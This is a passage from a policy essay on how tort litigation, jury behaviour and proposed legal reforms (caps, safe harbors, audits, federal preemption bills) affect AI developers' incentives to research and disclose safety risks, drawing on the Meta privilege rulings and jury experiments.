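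She applied the crime-fraud exception, under which legal advice loses its protection if the client sought it to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. The District had to show only probable cause, a low standard. She wrote in a footnote that whether Meta had acted on the advice was not before the court.

Meta disagreed with the ruling. It called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). The second statement could be true even if researchers followed the advice, because they could leave a finding out of a report and still keep the data. But executives mostly read reports and presentations, so leaving a finding out can keep it from the people who can change the product. And if lawyers blocked a study before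 it began, there would be no findings to delete.

Some legal editing is harmless or even useful. A researcher who writes that a feature "causes" depression, when the data show only a correlation, should correct the sentence whether or not anyone is suing. The first three documents, as described, go well beyond such corrections, because the stated reason for the changes was how enforcers or plaintiffs might use the research, not whether it was accurate.

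Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to intervene before the case ended. In July 2026 that court refused, finding no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief supporting Meta's request. Because that standard is demanding, the refusal does not mean the appeals judges would have ruled as Williams did.

In January 2026, however, a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, also in California, ruled that an employee's exchanges with in-house lawyers, who had urged changes to a slide deck, were privileged, but he ordered Meta to produce the original deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social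 media MDL*, 2026).

Under Kang's ruling, a developer gains little by having lawyers soften a research report, because the plaintiffs can get the first version and compare it with the final one. Jurors who saw both might react much as the Miami jurors may have reacted to Tesla's missing crash data. Under Williams's ruling, the plaintiffs can also read the lawyers' advice, which should discourage lawyers from giving it, or at least from putting it in writing. Neither ruling applies to a study that the company never started. If courts make it harder to hide findings but do nothing about missing research, a company that fears what it might find has more reason not to do the research.

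### Choosing not to know

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that tort law rewards manufacturers for remaining ignorant of their products' long-term dangers. People who blame a chemical for their illness usually have to prove that it can cause such an illness, and the manufacturer is often in the best position to do the research. Most plaintiffs will lack the evidence to win if the manufacturer does no research, so a manufacturer that does the research pays for studies that may be used in suits against it.

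Social media resembles toxic products fairly closely. Causation is hard to prove, as in K.G.M.'s case, and the company holds most of the data that could show whether its design contributed to the harm. Without Meta's internal research, the plaintiffs' lawyers would have had a harder time proving causation and might have had no evidence of what executives knew.

Ignorance would protect a chatbot developer less in a case like Reyes's, because her log contains the wrong answer and a doctor can testify about what the painkiller did to her kidneys. Her lawyers could win without any internal studies. Such studies matter more if the alleged harm is gradual, such as dependence on a companion chatbot or a slow worsening of delusions. Lawyers can't establish from one person's log how often such chats do harm, and outside researchers usually can't see enough chats to find out. Fear of liability is therefore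 more likely to suppress research on how chatbots affect people over months than tests for dangerous answers to a single question.

The Meta documents don't show how common this is. They became public because Meta's researchers wrote things down and governments sued and fought for access. A company that decided in a meeting never to study the question would leave almost no record, so the known cases may understate the problem. They could also exaggerate it, since the states' lawyers looked for the worst examples in the files of one very large and unpopular company. A fairer test would measure how much safety research companies begin before and after a suit, and compare that with similar companies that were not sued. The companies have those figures, but a developer worried that its files could be used against it in court has little reason to publish them.

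## Proposals to change what juries decide

Most proposals to reform jury trials aim to make verdicts more accurate or awards smaller. These changes might be fairer to the company that pays, but they don't guarantee safer products. A reform gives a developer more reason to invest in safety only if it increases how much the developer expects real care to reduce its liability payments. If paperwork would reduce those payments just as much, the developer will invest in paperwork instead. If no amount of care would reduce them, it may withdraw the product.

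### Splitting the trial

Courts sometimes split a trial so that jurors decide fault before they hear evidence about damages. Some legal scholars would go further and have jurors judge the defendant's precautions before they learn that anyone got hurt. If this worked perfectly, it would eliminate hindsight bias, which weakened the firm's incentive to take thorough care in the earlier example.

An injury is hard to hide from a jury, though. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) points out that jurors can guess why they are at a trial, and that an injured plaintiff may have to testify in the first stage, perhaps in a wheelchair. Some witnesses would have to appear twice. A chatbot case might be easier to split, because jurors can read the question and answer in the log without Reyes testifying. The paper also cites an experiment in which defendants won more often in split trials, but careless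 defendants may have benefited as much as careful ones.

Even an ordinary split of the trial into stages might keep some evidence from influencing decisions it shouldn't affect. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2009) describes an experiment by Greene and colleagues in which mock jurors deciding liability considered how badly the plaintiff was hurt, which should affect only damages. *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation* (Shea Adams and Bourgeois, 2006) reports an experiment in which 59 mock juries of five to seven people deliberated on the same product case. Some heard all the evidence at once, while others decided compensatory and punitive damages in separate stages. The split made compensatory awards more consistent and extremely high ones less common.

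But splitting trials has also raised punitive awards in experiments, according to *Determining Punitive Damages* (Robbennolt, 2002). Nor does it seem to help jurors follow the case, since jurors in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Landsman, Diamond and colleagues, 1998) recalled the evidence and instructions equally well in split and single trials.

Deciding compensatory and punitive damages in separate stages would do little to help the developer in Reyes's case. The test report and the vice president's email both bear on whether the developer was careless, so jurors would see them in the first stage. Separate stages would not have helped Tesla much in Benavides either, because jurors would still have heard about the missing crash data when they decided liability.

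### Warning jurors about hindsight

A warning is much cheaper than a second stage. The table shows five tested warnings: one from Kamin and Rachlinski's flood study, one from Conklin, and three from earlier studies that Conklin reviewed.

| Case | What the warning told jurors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Consider how events could have turned out differently | No difference: 57.7% found the city liable without it, 56.0% with it |
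| Audit | Jurors in such cases have shown hindsight bias | No reduction |
| Audit, stronger version | The same, and that using the outcome is inappropriate and unfair | Less bias |
| Patent | Avoid using hindsight | No reduction |
| Prank or political rally | People overestimate the chance of events they know happened | Average estimate of the risk fell from 56.0% to 41.9% |

Conklin believes that his warning, the last in the table, worked because participants read it before they knew anything about the case. In the other studies, participants already knew the outcome when they were warned. This was true even in Kamin and Rachlinski's study, where the judge gave part of the warning before the first witness but had already described the flood. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected a different problem, which was that methods that had reduced the bias elsewhere made people state or write down reasons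 for other outcomes, while their jurors only had to imagine them. A detailed verdict form might make real jurors state or write down such reasons.

Conklin's result is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. His 132 online participants read a few sentences about a prank that caused a heart attack or a speech that led to two killings. They estimated how likely the injury had been but did not deliberate or give a verdict. No group estimated the risk without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether 41.9% is closer to an unbiased estimate or too low.

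More importantly for incentives, the study did not compare how people judged careful and careless defendants. In the example with hindsight, jurors held the firm liable 90% of the time after light care and 57% after thorough care. If a warning lowered only the rate after thorough care, by 20 percentage points, thorough care would save the firm $415,000 instead of $315,000. If it lowered both rates by 20 points, thorough care would save only $215,000. A warning that makes jurors more lenient toward everyone can therefore weaken the incentive to be careful.

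*Hindsight Bias & Tort Liability* (1999) recommends testing fairly even-handed changes before adopting rules that favor defendants. These changes include explaining hindsight bias to jurors, letting them take notes and ask questions, and requiring unanimous verdicts again. Testing these first seems sensible, since the experiments are cheap to run and a warning about hindsight bias does little damage if it fails.

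### Explaining what damages are for

Jurors setting punitive damages mostly think about what the defendant deserves and neglect deterrence, according to Robbennolt. A judge could explain that the award will also affect what other companies do. Cho and colleagues' Korean experiment included a short video making this point about liability in general.

Jurors would probably listen to their instructions. In *The “Kettleful of Law” in Real Jury Deliberations*, Diamond, Murphy and Rose analyzed the discussions of fifty real civil juries and found that they paid substantial attention to their instructions and came to understand most of the law reasonably well. But jurors can understand an instruction and still reject it. Viscusi's mock jurors would not or could not follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

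A narrower instruction might be easier to accept. A judge could tell jurors that a written risk analysis is not in itself a sign of malice, and that they may count a serious search for dangers in the company's favor. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly suggest that legislatures make investigating and documenting risks evidence that a developer was not negligent. This rule would directly reward developers for looking for risks, but jurors would still have to notice when a developer had documented a danger and then done nothing about it.

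### Caps on punitive damages

Advocates of caps want to protect companies from ruinous awards, and the economic models partly support them. In the chatbot example, a cap equal to compensation stopped large awards from pushing the firm to take excessive care. Caps can also keep a useful product on the market if an occasional enormous award would otherwise make it unprofitable.

A cap on punitive damages does less to reduce the fear of testing. A modest rise in damages was enough to make the firm skip its $20,000 test, and a cap equal to compensatory damages still lets the total double. A low fixed cap, such as Virginia's $350,000, removes most of the added damages that discourage testing, but it also removes most of the penalty for postponing a filter to meet a launch date.

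Jurors may also respond to a cap in ways its supporters did not intend. In experiments that Robbennolt reviews, mock jurors who could not award punitive damages gave more for pain and suffering, and in one study total damages were about the same either way. Robbennolt and Christina Studebaker also found that mock jurors who knew about a cap used it as an anchor. Higher caps produced higher and more variable awards, and when the cap was well above what people would otherwise have awarded, awards were higher than with no cap. Several states, including Florida and Virginia, therefore forbid telling jurors about the cap, though some jurors may know about it anyway.

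### Letting judges set the amount

Some states let the judge decide how much a defendant pays in punitive damages. The argument for this depends partly on whether judges would decide differently from juries. In an earlier experiment by Robbennolt, trial judges and jury-eligible citizens considered the same malpractice case against a health insurer. Ninety-one percent of the citizens and 85% of the judges chose to award punitive damages. The amounts did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the judges' awards varied as much as the citizens'.

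Robbennolt suggests that judges and jurors may differ more when it is less clear that the defendant deserves punishment. A developer that found a danger and fixed only part of it would often be in that position. Judges also have a better idea than jurors of what other courts award.

A judge can also give written reasons, which would show developers what to fix and could matter more to other companies than the amount of the award. The Benavides jury never said what it was punishing Tesla for. Opponents can fairly reply that punitive damages are meant partly to express a community's outrage, and that a more detailed verdict form could get reasons from a jury too.

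### Sharing awards with the public

Under a split-award law, part of the punitive damages goes to a public fund instead of the plaintiff. Sharkey counted eight states with such laws at the time of *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003). Oregon gave 60% to a fund for crime victims. Colorado's highest court had struck down the state's law as an unconstitutional taking of property. Ohio had no such law, but its highest court created a similar arrangement in one case, offering the plaintiff $10 million of a $30 million award and sending most of the rest to cancer research.

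In theory, such a law can leave the defendant's incentives alone, since a company that pays $10 million loses the same amount whoever receives it. Sharkey describes a model by Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che in which the defendant pays more and the plaintiff receives less. Companies take the same care as before, but plaintiffs bring fewer suits, which saves legal costs.

Sharkey would go further and treat part of the award as compensation for other people the defendant harmed. This suits a case where a chatbot gave fifty users the same wrong answer but only Reyes sued. It might also avoid the constitutional ban on punishing a company for harm to people outside the case, at least for victims in the same state, because the money would no longer be a punishment. But jurors would have to estimate the harm to people they never met, and those people might later sue too.

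Most cases settle, and a split-award law can reduce what the company pays in a settlement. Suppose Reyes has a 40% chance of winning $1.6 million in compensation and $6.4 million in punitive damages. With the legal costs used earlier, she and the developer would settle for between $2.5 million and $4.7 million. If the state took 60% of any punitive award but nothing from a settlement, she would gain by accepting anything above about $960,000. If they split the difference, she would then receive about $2.83 million instead of $3.6 million, and the developer would save roughly $770,000 without making anything safer.

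### Safe harbors

A compliance safe harbor protects a company from liability if it follows certain rules. Supporters argue that a company should not have to satisfy a regulator and then defend the same decision to a jury. A clear rule could also protect a careful developer from being judged in hindsight and give it less reason to withdraw from the market.

The result depends almost entirely on what the developer must do to qualify. The table uses the chatbot example with the uncertain jury and an assumed cost of $0.1 million for a safety document.

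| Requirement for immunity | Cheapest choice for the firm | Expected cost to the firm | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety document | Document, no care | $0.1m | 2% |
| Light care | Light care | $0.5m | 1% |
| Thorough care | Thorough care | $0.8m | 0.5% |
| Exhaustive care | Thorough care, without immunity | $1.05m | 0.5% |

A safe harbor that requires thorough care is better than the uncertain jury, because the firm takes the same care and is less likely to withdraw. But legislators would have to know what thorough care is and update the requirements as it changed. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional protection would give companies less reason to exceed the requirements, and could freeze safety practice while people still know little about AI safety. This objection is strong for frontier models but weaker for settled problems, such as wrong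 answers about common drug combinations.

### Protecting internal reviews

States generally limit malpractice plaintiffs' access to hospital peer reviews, in which doctors examine one another's mistakes. A similar privilege for AI developers would keep internal safety reviews out of court. In the earlier example, a firm with this protection would run the $20,000 test, because the report could no longer increase the damages.

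The same privilege could hide evidence that a company ignored a danger. If the developer had labeled the 4% test report a safety review, Reyes might never have learned of it, and the vice president could have postponed the filter with much less risk of punitive damages. A broad privilege would also permit some of what Judge Williams objected to in Meta's dealings with its researchers.

A narrower privilege might protect candid opinions and recommendations but not test results, or protect a report only if the developer sent it to a regulator and acted on it within a fixed time. Developers could not use it simply to hide what they knew. But they would be less certain what it covered, and a cautious lawyer might still advise against running the test.

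### Later repairs as evidence

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops plaintiffs from using a safety measure adopted after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. Judges may still admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the defendant disputes that. The rule exists so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. It also covers strict liability claims, unlike California's version.

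Extending the federal approach to every state would remove one reason to delay a fix, but probably not a large one. Medical device makers held back products even when facing suits in federal court, where plaintiffs' use of evidence of later fixes is already limited, and OpenAI added parental controls despite the gap in California's rule. In Ault, California's highest court reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits just to keep an improvement out of evidence. That reasoning seems even more likely to hold for software that a company can update overnight.

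The rule also leaves out much of what an AI developer worries about. It does not cover updates made before the plaintiff's injury, even if they came after someone else's. Many federal courts apply it to repairs but not to the investigations that led to them, so jurors might still see the results of a better test of an old model. Protecting these investigations too would do more to encourage retesting, but it would raise the same problem as a privilege for internal reviews.

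### Letting a malfunction reach the jury

Ramakrishnan proposes that a plaintiff who proves a model clearly malfunctioned be able to take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Many states already have such a rule for defective products. A malfunction might be conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, or a failure to meet a clear expectation of safety. His examples include a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide.

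One of his reasons is that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, may still own shares in those companies, or need their permission to test new systems.

The proposal would also give developers less reason to avoid research, because they could no longer count on a lack of evidence in their files to get a case thrown out. They would want to have good tests and safeguards to show jurors, but they might also show them impressive memos. Jurors could also treat the malfunction as proof of carelessness. Developers would then pay however careful they had been, and might withdraw products that even thorough testing could not keep from malfunctioning. The rule would do little about gradual harms, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, which may involve no single clear malfunction.

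### Penalties for not looking

Ramakrishnan also suggests that a developer that loses a case should pay extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire competent, independent outsiders to investigate such risks periodically. After a catastrophe, the company's officers and directors could be personally liable if it had not hired such outsiders.

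This directly targets the fear of testing. In the earlier example, running the $20,000 test raised the firm's expected cost by $170,000 because the report would double the damages. An extra award of more than $68 million for not testing, on top of the $100 million in compensation, would make testing cheaper than not testing. A penalty this large would seriously threaten a smaller company, which might leave the market instead.

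Jurors would also have to decide whether an investigation had been reasonable and an evaluator truly independent. A developer could hire a friendly firm, limit what it examined and file the report for its lawyers. Another of Ramakrishnan's proposals would penalize a developer after a catastrophe if it had left out a concrete precaution that a comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. This test is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because jurors can compare two real products. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully fix the bad incentives that liability creates, and concludes that governments must require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs.

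### Published promises and outside audits

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar requirement (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

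Either side can use such a document as evidence. Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test every major model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and a model later helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers. If the developer skipped the tests, the plaintiffs can show jurors that it broke its own rule. If it ran the tests and fixed the problems they revealed, its lawyers can present the promise and the results as proof of reasonable care. Jurors can then judge the company by a standard it wrote before the attack, which may reduce the influence of hindsight.

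A company can make this standard easy to meet by making vague promises. "We assess risks regularly" is much harder to break than a promise to run specific tests, and the New Mexico verdict against Meta gives companies a reason to word their public statements carefully. The laws also focus on catastrophes. California's definition requires more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a framework written only to satisfy SB 53 might not help Reyes.

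An auditor can check whether the tests took place, whether staff could delay a launch and whether anyone acted on the results, none of which a published framework shows. Requiring audits also makes it harder for developers to avoid looking for problems out of fear that a jury might see the findings. Only Illinois requires these audits, but lawyers in other states could request the reports in discovery.

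An audit that only compares a developer's conduct with a vague promise offers reassurance without improving safety. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may also avoid awkward questions. For audits to reward safety investment more than paperwork, auditors would need access to the systems and raw results, and some authority to say that the promise itself is inadequate.

### Bills in Congress

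Congress could change or override much of this. Dozens of AI bills were pending in September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None of the main proposals on liability or preemption (replacing state law with federal law) appears to have passed by early December.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*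 (2026).

A single national rule would spare developers from following different state laws, and audits twice a year would be more frequent than those in Illinois. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze, and that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

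The freeze could suspend state rules on frontier models without blocking ordinary tort suits, because negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI development. But this isn't certain, because in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices that differ from federal ones also barred many injury claims. A clause that expressly preserved tort suits would avoid years of litigation over the question.

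Senate negotiators were working on a different draft in September. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a release could prevent harm too large for any developer to pay for. The duty of care would affect what juries decide only if injured people could sue under it.

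A House Democrat's draft, covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would instead make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Making it easier to sue could affect a safety budget more than the size of any one award. The $5 million filter in Reyes's case would pay for itself once about one in eighteen injured users brought a claim costing $3 million. If only one in thirty sues now, a modest increase in suits would give the developer a financial reason to buy the filter. More suits would also raise the cost of products that no filter can fix, and developers might withdraw them.
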